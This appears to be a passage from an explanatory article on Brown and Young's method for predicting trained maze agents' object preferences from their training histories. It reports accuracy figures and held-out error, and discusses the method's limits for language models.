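Across 298 agents, the method correctly predicted which of two objects an agent preferred 87.7% of the time, excluding near-ties. That figure comes from the same data the researchers used to set the method's 57 adjustable parameters. When they held back a quarter of the training histories, the average error was 0.153, hardly worse than on the full data and well below the 0.368 expected from random guessing. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the preferences of agents with two stages much better than chance.

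The order of the stages mattered less than the example suggests. A version that ignored order still got 87.1% right, while one that used only the last stage got 77.3%. Most of the improvement came from knowing everything the agent had trained on, and knowing the order added little.

A nursery teacher who has just met a three-year-old can use experience with other children to predict a good deal about the child's behaviour next year, even without knowing what the parents have praised. This works because children share inborn drives and mature in similar ways. Brown and Young also used other learners, setting their parameters by observing many agents, but those agents had the same design and differed mainly in their training. To predict a new agent, they had to know which objects it had trained on.

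The method is still far from making predictions about language models. Brown and Young used one type of network in one kind of maze, and they already knew which features might matter. Nobody has a similar list of everything a language model might come to value, or hundreds of copies trained in systematically different ways. Outsiders usually don't know the training history either, which may be one reason they fall back on comparisons with children.
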